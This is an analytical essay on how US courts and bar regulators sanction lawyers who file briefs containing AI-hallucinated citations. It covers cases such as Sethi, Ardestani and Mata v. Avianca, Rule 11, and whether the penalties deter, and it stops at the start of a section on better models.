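An authority can move much faster if another body has already established the facts. On 3 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each over a brief containing AI hallucinations, suspended them from practising before it for six months and told their firm to certify its use of AI in filings for two years. The lawyers had asked to correct the brief without disclosing that AI was involved. According to Vaquill, they also told the court that AI "was not used" and later that its use was "possible", and the court gave this "repeated failure of candor" as the reason for the penalties.

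One of them, Mike Singh Sethi, also worked in the immigration courts, which belong to the Department of Justice and not to the federal judiciary. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) records what happened next:

- *15 June:* Disciplinary counsel for the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security asked the Board to suspend him immediately.
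- *1 July:* The Board did so.
- *6 July:* Sethi asked it to lift the suspension.
- *15 September:* The Board refused, and imposed six months to match the Ninth Circuit's penalty.
- *1 October:* It made the decision a precedent for later cases.

Sethi argued that he posed no undue risk to the public, that a duty to disclose AI use or verify citations would be enough, and that his clients would suffer if he were suspended. He had also taken steps to avoid repeating the mistake. The Board found his claims about clients vague and speculative. In any case, its regulations require an immediate suspension once it has a certified copy of a federal court's suspension order. They also create a presumption that the final penalty should follow the court's.

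He could have overcome that presumption by showing that the Ninth Circuit's evidence was seriously weak. He disputed that he had knowingly misled the court and asked for a hearing on the point. But he had admitted the facts alleged in the notice, and the Board held that he hadn't rebutted the presumption.

The Board imposed its own penalty 15 weeks after the Ninth Circuit's decision, whereas Wilson's case took about 18 months. The drawback of this speed is that a mistake in the original decision would carry over into the new one. The Board allowed for this by saying it could reconsider if the Ninth Circuit suspended or reversed its order. It also backdated the penalty to 13 June, so the two suspensions run together and end in mid-December.

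Neither suspension affects Sethi's state licence, so the Ninth Circuit had its order served on the State Bar of California.

Other courts also police their own lawyers in this way. The standing disciplinary panel of the Fourth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, demanded an explanation from a lawyer who had cited three nonexistent cases. He had told the judges that his sources were LexisNexis, Westlaw and Google. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

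### Why fake citations come to light

In each of these cases, somebody outside the lawyer's firm had a reason to check the brief. An opponent wants to win and has the skill and database subscriptions to look up every cited case. The judge has to read the cited cases anyway before ruling. Nebraska's justices pointed out that a simple search, even of the court's own free online library, would have exposed Lake's errors.

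Investigators can also easily prove that a cited case doesn't exist. They need no expert witness, and they don't have to identify the tool that produced the citation, which they often can't do. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. According to Vaquill, it held 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026, and only 117 of them named a tool.

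After a judge finds AI misuse, the licensing body can learn of it in several ways. The judge can refer the lawyer to the bar, send the bar a copy of the order, or tell the lawyer to send one. In December 2025 a federal judge in California ordered the law firm Hagens Berman and one of its lawyers to report their own sanctions to the State Bar. California lawyers must also report most sanctions above $1,000, even without a referral. In April 2026 a federal judge there fined a lawyer $1,001, probably choosing the amount with that duty in mind.

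### From flagged case to discipline

Judges refer a minority of flagged cases to licensing bodies. When Ham reviewed the database in mid-January 2026, it listed 806 cases worldwide, 430 involving self-represented litigants and 312 involving lawyers. Judges had imposed financial penalties in at least 186 cases and referred 70 to regulators. If all 70 concerned lawyers, judges referred about 22% of the cases involving lawyers.

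By 10 October the database had grown to 2,184 cases. Of the 587 American entries that involved lawyers, Vaquill counted 116, or about 20%, marked as involving a professional sanction. That is close to Ham's figure, but Ham counted referrals worldwide, while Vaquill's later count comes from a yes-or-no column that doesn't show whether the sanction was a referral, a ban from one court or something else.

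A fortnight of entries gives a better idea of what happens to the rest. For 23 April to 6 May 2026, the database listed 15 American decisions about lawyers' use of AI:

| What the judge did | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Referred the lawyer to the bar | 1 |
| Sent the order to the bar and the client | 1 |
| Asked the lawyer to explain, with the outcome still open | 4 |
| Imposed a fine, training, a struck brief, an admonishment or only a warning | 9 |

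Some of those nine lawyers may have had to report themselves, so the number of referrals may understate how many cases regulators learn about. Judges may also hesitate to refer lawyers because each referral adds to a long queue, and because a lawyer who apologises at once for a single bad citation may seem to have suffered enough. In April 2026, the California Courts Newsroom article *'Figuring Out How to Deal With This'* described courts across the country as unsure how aggressively to pursue formal discipline.

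The database covers what courts did, so it can't show how many referrals led to a penalty from a licensing body. The public suspensions in Colorado and Ohio, the temporary suspension in Nebraska, and the agreed penalties in California and Minnesota are few compared with the 116 marked entries. Regulators might be treating lawyers leniently, as critics of the boards expect, or dealing with them through private admonitions.

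Regulators may also be slow. Of the 587 American entries, 568 date from 2025 or 2026. At California's average of 757 days, a lawyer whom a judge referred in autumn 2025 wouldn't reach the State Bar Court until late 2027. Jean Cha, who defends lawyers there, has already seen a "huge uptick" in disciplinary cases over AI. The State Bar of Arizona's *Warning* (2025) reported that several such cases had reached that bar by December 2025. Slowness probably explains much of the gap, but the number of penalties in 2027 and 2028 will be a much better test of leniency.

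### What nobody checks

Every disciplinary case described above began with a lawyer's court filing. Lawyers also use AI to write contracts, wills, settlement letters and advice. The State Bar of California's *COPRAC Advisory Regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hallucinations* (2026) tells them to verify AI-assisted work "in any context", but outside court few people can tell when they don't.

Suppose Moran asks a chatbot to draft a shop lease, and it leaves out the tenant's right to renew. Her client signs it. The omission comes to light five years later, when the landlord wants the shop back, and it looks like ordinary bad drafting. The client may sue for malpractice, or may never learn that the lease should have included that right. Either way, no judge has looked up a cited case and found that it doesn't exist, and a complaint to the bar would probably not mention AI. Confidentiality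 breaches are even harder to notice.

The people who check court papers also miss some errors. Ham counted 611 cases involving fabricated material, 336 involving a misstated ruling and 222 involving a false quotation, and some cases fell into more than one group. These figures probably exaggerate the share of fabrications, which are easier to catch than a misstated ruling in a real case. An opponent who has no lawyer, or who never replies to the brief, is less likely to catch either. Charlotin warns that his database doesn't cover all fake citations.

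### Complaints written by AI

AI may also lengthen regulators' queues by making complaints easier to write. Ashley Krenelka Chase, in *Synthetic Grievances*, argues that chatbots will produce a flood of complaints against lawyers, especially criminal defense lawyers. A convicted client, a relative or a fellow prisoner can ask a chatbot for a bar complaint against a public defender and get several pages of numbered allegations with ethics rules and case citations, some of them invented. Writing the complaint takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but the regulator may need hours or days to check the citations, interview witnesses and read the case file.

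Chase, a law professor at Stetson University, says intake staff are used to short complaints in people's own words, which they can assess quickly. A polished complaint may look serious enough to investigate. She expects public defenders to suffer most, because they already attract many complaints and have little time to answer them. She also expects some to protect themselves by writing long notes for the bar when they should be preparing a defence, or by avoiding risks that might have helped the client.

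She acknowledges that no information is readily available on how many complaints AI has written, so this remains a prediction. Court records make it plausible. Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, and people who use AI to draft motions could just as easily use it to complain about a lawyer.

Chase wants complainants to disclose any use of AI and verify what it wrote, and regulators to use software to sort complaints and spot invented citations. She would also have regulators dismiss baseless complaints quickly and penalise people who repeatedly file in bad faith. But quick dismissal could let real misconduct go unnoticed. A prisoner whose lawyer missed an appeal deadline might use a chatbot because he writes badly, and it might add two fake cases to a true story. Staff could easily spot the fake cases and dismiss the complaint,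 but they would need to check the court file to find out whether the lawyer missed the deadline, whoever wrote the complaint.

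## Do the penalties fit the misconduct?

When choosing a penalty for a faulty brief, disciplinary authorities in many US states look to the American Bar Association's sanctions standards, while judges who punish lawyers during a case mostly rely on court rules. They may reach very different results for the same brief.

### How the standards set a penalty

The Association's standards work in two stages. The first sets a starting penalty based on the duty broken, the harm and the lawyer's state of mind. Lawyers act with intent when they want the bad result, with knowledge when they understand what they are doing but don't aim for that result, and with negligence when they miss a serious risk that a careful lawyer would have noticed. If a lawyer broke several duties, the most serious breach determines the starting penalty.

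The second stage raises or lowers the penalty. Earlier discipline, long experience, a dishonest motive, a pattern of misconduct and a refusal to admit it count against the lawyer. A clean record, remorse, personal problems, penalties that others have already imposed and prompt efforts to repair the harm count in the lawyer's favour.

On that scale, the starting penalty for Ms Moran's unchecked brief is still a reprimand, even though her client lost his claim. If she had discovered the mistake the next day and said nothing, her knowledge would have raised it to suspension.

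The standards have no level between negligence and knowledge. This is a problem in AI cases because a lawyer who never opens the cited cases seems worse than negligent but doesn't know they are fake. In Lake's case, Nebraska's Supreme Court accepted that such avoidance can count as knowledge. California instead uses a category of gross negligence.

### Ardestani's 30 days

California's own standards work similarly, and Sepideh Ardestani's case shows how they apply to one bad filing. In March 2025 she asked a federal judge to reconsider an order sending her client's wage claim to arbitration. In its *Order Sanctioning Plaintiff's Counsel, Sepideh Ardestani* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found 18 of the motion's 24 citations faulty. Two of the cases didn't exist, ten didn't contain the words she quoted and twelve didn't support her point. Some had more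 than one fault.

Judge Dena Coggins found that Ardestani had had three chances to explain herself. When her opponents listed the errors, Ardestani called them "trivial formatting issues". At a hearing, she blamed handwritten notes, which she thought she had mixed up with research for a friend. She repeated this in her written answer to the judge, but a sentence she described as her own summary of one case matched, word for word, a sentence from another court's decision. Coggins didn't decide whether Ardestani had used AI, because a false citation misleads the court wherever it came from. She fined Ardestani $1,500 and sent the order to the State Bar.

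Ardestani then reached an agreement with the State Bar's prosecutors, recorded in the State Bar Court of California's *Stipulation re Facts, Conclusions of Law, and Disposition* (2026). She admitted committing two breaches by filing the motion unchecked. The first, incompetence, carries a presumed penalty of reproval or suspension. The second, moral turpitude through gross negligence, carries actual suspension or disbarment, so this harsher range applied.

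Two facts counted against her: the time she had cost one of the country's busiest federal courts, and her lack of candour. Four counted in her favour:

- She had practised for 14 years without discipline.
- Nine people, six of them lawyers, vouched for her character.
- She had been caring for her father, who has late-stage Parkinson's disease.
- She settled before the State Bar filed charges.

She agreed to a one-year suspension, with 30 days to be served and the rest spent on probation. She must also pass an ethics exam, take ten hours of technology training (at least half of it about AI), and pay $1,000. The usual payment was $2,500, but the parties lowered it because the misconduct concerned one case and her settlement had saved the State Bar time. A State Bar judge approved the agreement in April 2026 and recommended it to the state Supreme Court.

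Under the Association's standards, the unchecked motion alone would probably have led to a reprimand, unless a court treated her failure to check as knowledge. Her later explanations could have justified suspension if prosecutors had charged them as deliberate falsehoods and proved the charge. The agreement used them only to increase the penalty for the motion.

AI doesn't seem to have made the penalty harsher. The parties' benchmark was a 1991 case in which a lawyer, Drociak, attached a client's pre-signed verification to answers the client hadn't checked. He also served a 30-day suspension, though with two years' probation. A more recent case makes Ardestani's penalty look severe. Joseph Dunn, a former executive director of the State Bar, received the same one-year suspension with 30 days served, over charges that he had intentionally misled its board about paying for a trip to Mongolia,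 according to the California Courts Newsroom's *Supreme Court Orders 30-Day Suspension for Ex-State Bar Executive Director Joseph Dunn* (2026). Intentional deception should normally bring a heavier penalty than gross negligence, though mitigating facts in each case may explain why the penalties match.

### What Rule 11 requires

By the time a licensing body acts, a judge has often already punished the lawyer. In federal civil cases, judges mainly do this under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge held that a fake opinion is not existing law.

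The lawyers in *Mata* had cited nine invented cases in response to an airline's motion to dismiss. When the judge asked for copies, they supplied excerpts with real judges' names on them. Besides the $5,000 fine, the judge ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

A judge can consider a Rule 11 penalty in two ways:

- *On the opponent's motion.* The lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, a period known as the safe harbour. If the lawyer doesn't, the judge can order payment of the opponent's legal fees.
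- *On the judge's own initiative.* The judge orders the lawyer to explain the filing. There is no safe harbour, but any fine goes to the court and the rule doesn't provide for the opponent's fees.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a penalty must be limited to "what suffices to deter repetition" by the lawyer or others in a similar position. The rule doesn't cover disputes over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

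Federal appeals courts disagree about what a judge must find to impose Rule 11 sanctions without a motion. Most ask whether a reasonable lawyer would have checked. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct "akin to contempt", and the Second Circuit requires bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen*, a lawyer in the Second Circuit cited three fake cases that his client, Michael Cohen, had sent him. The lawyer believed that another lawyer had found them. The judge thought this showed extreme carelessness at most and imposed no penalty. In the Ninth Circuit, Ardestani's judge found conduct akin to contempt, partly because Ardestani was repeatedly evasive. An honest admission may therefore help a lawyer in these four circuits avoid Rule 11 sanctions altogether.

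### How widely court penalties vary

The fullest review of these cases, *Harboring No Hallucinations* by Brooklyn Law School professor Alberto Rodriguez (2026), collected 50 federal cases from June 2023 to November 2025 in which judges decided whether to punish lawyers under Rule 11 over fabricated or misrepresented material. Judges punished lawyers in 43 of the cases and imposed fines in 31 of those, ranging from $250 to $7,500 for an individual lawyer. In just over half of the 31 cases, the fines came to $2,000 or less. Rodriguez left out of his tables other cases in which judges only warned the lawyer.

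Fines from appeals courts vary as well. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*, while the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, double the highest individual fine in Rodriguez's review.

The table compares some of the trial-court cases.

| Case | Faulty material | Fine | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* | Three nonexistent cases | None | Warning |
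| *Buchanan v. Vuori* | One nonexistent case, eight invented quotations | $250 | Judge found the lawyer unfit to represent the class |
| *Benjamin v. Costco* | Five nonexistent cases | $1,000 | Lawyer had to send the order to the client |
| *United States v. Hayes* | One nonexistent case | $1,500 | Lawyer had to send the order to every judge in the district |
| *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics* (Ardestani) | 18 faulty citations, including two nonexistent cases | $1,500 | Order went to the client and the State Bar |
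| *Mata v. Avianca* | Nine nonexistent cases | $5,000 for two lawyers | Letters to the client and the judges |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Five faulty citations | None | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral |

The size of the fine has little to do with the number of faults. The lawyer in *Hayes* paid as much for one fake case as Ardestani paid for 18 faulty citations. But the fine can be the least important part of the penalty, because a lawyer who can't represent a class of plaintiffs may lose fees worth far more than $250.

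In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case in Alabama, Judge Anna Manasco rejected fines as inadequate. According to Farashahi and Gandhi (2025), two lawyers who analysed her order, she criticised "the reprimands and modest fines that have become common". Because the faulty citations appeared in discovery motions, she couldn't use Rule 11 and relied on other powers. She publicly reprimanded the lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to their licensing bodies. She also required them to give the order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their other pending cases. A lawyer might find these sanctions worse than a fine of several thousand dollars.

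Another judge in the same district went further in May 2026. H. Gregory Harp had filed a brief with invented quotations attributed to four real cases. Yona (2026) reports in *Alabama Attorney Suspended for Filing False Quotes and Deleting ChatGPT Account* that Harp first denied using ChatGPT, then admitted using a free version for proofreading. When Judge Harold Mooty ordered him to hand over his chat history, he submitted an unsigned page stating that it no longer existed. Screenshots showed that he had bought a paid account four days before filing the brief and cancelled it in April, after the judge began asking questions. Mooty held him in contempt, removed him from the case, suspended him from practising in that federal district for six months and referred him to the state bar.

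### Candour after discovery

Harp was penalized more for the cover-up than for the quotations. In *After the Hallucination* (2026), Adam Feldman, who writes the legal newsletter Legalytics, tested whether this holds more widely. He reviewed 100 recent American cases from Damien Charlotin's database, all resolved and all involving lawyers, and drew his main findings from those with a meaningful link to AI, a final ruling and enough detail about how the lawyer responded.

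The seriousness of the original error mattered most, and nearly every highly serious error led to serious consequences. Serious consequences were also much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others or repeated the mistake after a warning, and much less common when they promptly admitted the error.

This doesn't prove that admitting a mistake lowers the penalty. Lawyers who made small errors may find them easier to admit. Feldman also relied on what judges wrote, and a judge who imposes a heavy penalty has reason to describe the lawyer's evasions at length.

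Some judges, however, have said that a lawyer's candour affected the penalty. The Fifth Circuit said in *Fletcher* that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The judge in *Benjamin* set a lower fine partly because of the lawyer's candour and regret. Disciplinary bodies reason similarly. The Ontario tribunal, for example, treated a lawyer's lies as worse than her unchecked use of ChatGPT.

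Although the judges and facts differed, the two Alabama cases suggest that candour can reduce the penalty in that district, but not to a small fine. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* admitted their misconduct but were still removed from the case and referred to the bar. Harp received those penalties as well as the suspension and the contempt finding.

Evasion doesn't always bring a larger fine. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) describes *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York appeal in which a lawyer cited at least 23 fabricated cases across five filings, more than half of them after the other side had pointed out the problem. The court fined the lawyer $7,500 in total, including $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 over 21 fabrications.

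### Are court penalties too light and erratic?

Rodriguez and several judges think fines have failed to discourage lawyers. The record clearly supports the complaint that penalties are erratic. Some variation is reasonable, because judges should consider candour, harm and repetition as well as the number of faults. But those factors can't explain why the same carelessness violates Rule 11 in one federal circuit and not in another.

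Whether fines are too light depends on their purpose. As compensation, they are tiny. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, a lawyer filed 11 documents with 28 false or misleading citations, and dealing with them cost the opponents $23,495.90. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, which involved false citations in four related cases, the cost was $85,567.75. The judges ordered repayment in both, but a $2,000 fine paid to the court would have given the opponents nothing.

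Rodriguez proposes four changes to Rule 11:

1. *Define a reasonable inquiry.* Official guidance would require lawyers to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and to review any argument that AI has written.
2. *Use one standard.* Judges would ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done, whoever raised the problem.
3. *Remove the safe harbour for nonexistent authorities.* Lawyers could no longer avoid a penalty by withdrawing a fake case within 21 days, though a judge could take the correction into account.
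4. *Make fees easier to recover.* Judges acting on their own initiative could order the lawyer to pay the opponent's costs.

The second change would do most to make penalties consistent, because Cohen's lawyer would have faced the same test as lawyers elsewhere. The fourth would tie the penalty more closely to the harm. At least one judge has already directed money to the injured party without a new rule, though it was only $1,485. Under the fourth change, however, a careless lawyer who faces an expensive law firm would pay more than one who makes the same mistake against a cheap firm.

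The third change, removing the safe harbour, is harder to assess. Rodriguez argues that the safe harbour stops an opponent from filing a sanctions motion for 21 days and lets a lawyer correct one fake case, avoid any penalty and file another. But removing it would take away the most certain reward for correcting an error immediately. His 50 cases can't show how often lawyers use the safe harbour well, because the judge had raised the issue in all of them, and judges rarely see the errors that lawyers correct quietly. None of the four changes would give judges a scale of penalties, so the amounts could remain erratic.

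The complaint that penalties are too light applies less well to licensing bodies. Ardestani was suspended for 30 days, when the likely sanction under the Association's standards was a reprimand. The fine and the suspension also have slightly different purposes, since Rule 11 is meant to prevent further bad filings and discipline is meant to protect the public.

### Are they too harsh on solo lawyers?

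Jean Cha, the California defence lawyer, has argued that discipline falls too heavily on small firms. A solo lawyer who is suspended for a month has nobody to take over the work, while a larger firm can move the files to a colleague. Solo lawyers also have no colleague to check a draft. Coggins gave little weight to Ardestani's family difficulties because she had co-counsel who could have helped. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a lawyer who practises alone.

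Still, the cases don't show that judges penalize solo lawyers more heavily for the same conduct. Harp worked independently, but he also lied and deleted evidence. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* belonged to a firm with its own AI committee and were still removed from the case. Rodriguez's tables don't record firm size, so they can't settle the question. There is better support for the complaint that the same penalty harms some lawyers more than others, and neither the Association's standards nor Rule 11 clearly allows for that.

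Florida's Supreme Court suspended Thomas Neusom for two years in a case that involved hallucinated citations. In *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context*, retired Florida judge Ralph Artigliere (2026) warns that lawyers and judges may treat this as the standard penalty for an AI mistake. The court's short order doesn't describe the misconduct, which is detailed only in the complaint and in the report of the referee who heard the evidence. Neusom had repeatedly ignored court orders, reargued points he had lost and failed to correct fake citations after his opponents identified them. He had also filed for bankruptcy in bad faith to avoid an eviction, and he didn't attend his own disciplinary hearing.

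Artigliere is right that *Neusom* can't show what penalty a single AI mistake deserves, and the same is true of Arleesha Wilson's indefinite suspension in Ohio. He predicts that others will misuse *Neusom* but gives no example of a court that has. California's prosecutors and Ardestani relied on the 1991 *Drociak* case instead.

Ardestani's case could also be misread as a finding of AI misuse. The State Bar announced it with two others as a lesson about checking citations as lawyers adopt new technology, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. But Ardestani denies using AI, and neither the federal judge nor the State Bar Court found that she had. The case shows how California responds to false citations, whether or not AI produced them.

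Artigliere recommends a test devised by law professor William Hamilton, so that penalties aren't based only on the presence of a fake case. The test covers the lawyer's state of mind, the steps taken to check the work, the response once the error was found, and the harm. It is close to the Association's standards, but it makes the lawyer's response a separate factor instead of leaving it to the second stage. That seems sensible for AI cases, where a judge can often learn more about the lawyer from the response than from the original mistake.

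### Who pays the penalty

Courts usually penalize the lawyer who signs the filing, since Rule 11 attaches responsibility to the signature. Judges sometimes divide the blame. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, the lawyer who drafted the motion paid $3,000, while two others who signed it paid $1,000 each. In *Dehghani v. Castro*, the judge fined the responsible lawyer $1,500 and ordered that lawyer to report the brief's drafter to state bar authorities.

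Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Judges apply this rule unevenly. In *Mattox*, the plaintiff's law firms had to cover their opponents' costs, and in *Jackson v. Auto-Owners*, a lawyer and his firm shared responsibility for a $1,000 fine. Manasco spared the firm in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where Rule 11 didn't apply, because it had policies against relying on unchecked AI and had responded well once the problem emerged. This gives firms a good reason to adopt such policies, but it also means that only the firm, and not the individual lawyer, can escape a penalty when a policy fails.

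Supervisors have their own duty to make sure others follow the rules, but they often escape punishment too. The judge in Ardestani's case pointed out that Ardestani could have asked her co-counsel for help, but fined only Ardestani. Licensing bodies mostly discipline individuals, so they are less able than judges to punish a firm.

Clients can lose more than their lawyers do. On the day the judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers, he also dismissed their client's claim because it was filed too late. Rodriguez points out that the lawyers had a real argument to make, since no binding decision had settled whether a bankruptcy could pause the time limit. They might have lost anyway, but their client never got that argument heard. The $5,000 fine went to the court, so the client would have had to sue his own lawyers to recover anything.

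## Do the penalties deter?

Some judges think the penalties don't deter. When Judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn* in July 2025, she wrote that the usual fines and reprimands were "insufficient deterrents", according to Law360's *Courts 'Turning Up The Heat' On AI Fake Citation Sanctions* (2025). But judges see only the lawyers whom earlier penalties failed to deter, not those who read about somebody else's fine and then checked every citation.

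### What deterrence theory predicts

Deterrence theory assumes that people weigh a penalty against what they gain by breaking a rule. It predicts that a penalty's certainty and speed matter more than its severity. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that a moderate punishment that is certain deters people more than a terrible one they hope to escape. Modern criminologists broadly agree with him about certainty, but have less evidence about speed. Most of their research concerns crimes such as theft and drink-driving, and professionals may respond differently because they have more to lose.

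If the theory holds for lawyers, discipline for AI misuse is weak in the two things that matter most, certainty and speed. Judges refer only about one flagged lawyer in five to a regulator, and the average California case takes 757 days to reach the State Bar Court. A court fine usually costs less than a suspension but comes much sooner. Under the theory, a $1,000 fine that almost always follows a fake citation would deter more than a suspension that a few lawyers serve two years later.

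### Does it pay to skip the check?

Suppose Ms Moran, whose chatbot invented three cases, could have looked up every citation in two hours. At $300 an hour, skipping the check saved her $600. If she cares only about money, she will skip the check whenever the penalty, multiplied by her chance of receiving it, is less than $600.

| Penalty | Cost to Moran | Skipping pays if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|
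| Median sum in American cases involving lawyers | $3,000 | 20% |
| A fine like the one in *Mata v. Avianca* | $5,000 | 12% |
| A suspension that costs her 100 hours of work | $30,000 | 2% |
| An Oregon lawyer's sanctions and costs in March 2026 | $109,700 | About 0.5% |

The median comes from Vaquill's analysis of Damien Charlotin's database and includes awards of opponents' fees. The Oregon order may have set a record, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

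Moran's chance of a penalty depends on whether the brief contains a fake, whether somebody notices and what the judge then does. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found only 69, about 12%, with a sum of $5,000 or more. So even if every unchecked brief contained a fake and somebody noticed every one, the threat of a $5,000 fine would barely make checking worthwhile. The financial risk is somewhat higher than in this calculation, because a few awards were much larger and some cases were still open.

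### What the sum leaves out

If Moran bills by the hour, she can charge her client for the time spent checking, so skipping the check may save her nothing. The calculation fits lawyers who work for a fixed fee or a share of the winnings, as many American plaintiffs' lawyers do. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, reviewed 114 American cases and found that plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% and defendants' lawyers in 31%. Payment arrangements might explain some of that gap, but so might staffing. About 90% of the firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices.

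Public shame can hurt a lawyer more than a fine. Christina Frohock, who teaches legal writing at the University of Miami, told Law360 that lawyers "rise and fall on our reputation". Manasco used this when she ordered the lawyers to circulate her decision. The same month, Judge David Leibowitz in Florida told a lawyer to attach the judge's sanctions order to any case the lawyer filed in the district for two years.

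Insurance, however, weakens deterrence. If Moran's client sues her for malpractice, her insurer will probably pay most of the compensation, so the harm to the client may cost her little more than a higher premium.

The calculation also assumes that Moran knows chatbots invent cases. In many of the cases that Pfefferkorn reviewed, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. Raising the fine from $5,000 to $50,000 will not deter a lawyer who thinks the risk is zero. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls expecting the publicity around *Mata* to warn lawyers off, and calls that assumption naive. Such ignorance should become rarer with time, though. Peter Joy, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told Law360 in 2025 that anyone who reads the news should know the danger.

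### Do punished lawyers do it again?

Joy was sure that the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*, and everyone else at their firm, would never repeat the mistake. That would be specific deterrence, which is easier to study than general deterrence because researchers can follow the people involved.

The early evidence is thin but fairly encouraging. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, roughly one in twenty of those involved. All five worked alone or in small firms. Four appeared twice, and the fifth, a family lawyer, appeared four times within 30 days. He may have filed some of the papers in those cases before any judge had penalised him, so they may not show that a penalty failed.

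The review ended in October 2025, so most of the lawyers had little time to reoffend. It also missed anyone whose second offense went unnoticed. A lawyer caught once may check more carefully, or may instead make errors that are harder to spot.

### Counting the cases

People who argue that penalties don't deter usually cite the growth of Charlotin's database. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 matters worldwide by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month.

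Most of these cases involve people without lawyers, whom professional discipline can't reach. For American lawyers, Vaquill counted the entries in the database's downloadable file by year:

- 2023: 4
- 2024: 14
- 2025: 207
- 2026, to 10 October: 361

That is an average of about 17 a month in 2025 and 39 a month in 2026.

In April 2026, Charlotin told OPB that the rate of cases was still increasing. By late November, however, he had logged fewer cases worldwide in each successive quarter of the year, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

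| Period in 2026 | Cases | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 4.1 |
| October to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

The first quarter's pace was close to the five or six cases a day that Ochsner reported for December 2025 in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. He added 150 entries between 10 October and late November but counted only 117 decisions for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries must date from before October. The fourth quarter would match the third quarter's pace if he found about 100 more decisions from October and November. That is possible, so the sharp drop at the end of the table is less certain than the gentler decline before it.

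Charlotin's entries include warnings as well as penalties, and some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. In early 2026 he apparently listed one Maryland case twice, under slightly different names.

### The missing denominator

The rise in cases doesn't prove that penalties failed, because lawyers also used AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a Law360 Pulse survey from summer 2026 in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opponents also learned to look for fake cases, and reporting improved. Charlotin started his database only in April 2025 and now finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, so his figures for 2023 and 2024 are probably too low.

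Measuring deterrence would require knowing what share of AI-assisted filings contain fabricated citations and how that share changes over time. The database includes only the fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by Clio, which sells legal software, compares about 955 documented hallucinations with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or about one hallucination per 42,000 cases. This ratio is a poor measure of how often AI misleads lawyers, because many of those cases never involved AI and many never reached the stage where anyone cites precedents.

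In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The share containing AI-generated text rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy relied on had not tested the detector on legal text. In their study, the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, which partly answers the objection but doesn't show how much AI text the detector missed.

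Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) describes a Stanford team's study of complaints in four state courts. The team found signs of AI writing in almost no complaints from 2022, but in over a third of those it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco together, excluding debt collection. The Stanford team also found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. For a steadier estimate, it compared new complaints with filings from before ChatGPT and with filings from Charlotin's database, which it treated as known AI writing.

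Neither study provides the missing number, because complaints usually cite few precedents and both studies mix lawyers with people who represent themselves. Taken at face value, the federal figures suggest that AI use grew 18-fold between 2023 and early 2026, while flagged cases involving American lawyers grew from 4 to an annual pace of about 465. Misuse would then have grown much faster than use, which is evidence against deterrence. Better detection and reporting could explain much of the difference, but nobody knows how much.

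Oliver Roberts wants courts to report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' administrative office, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). That would improve the count of sanctions, but courts would still have no record of the filings in which AI caused no trouble, or of the fakes that nobody noticed.

### Better models

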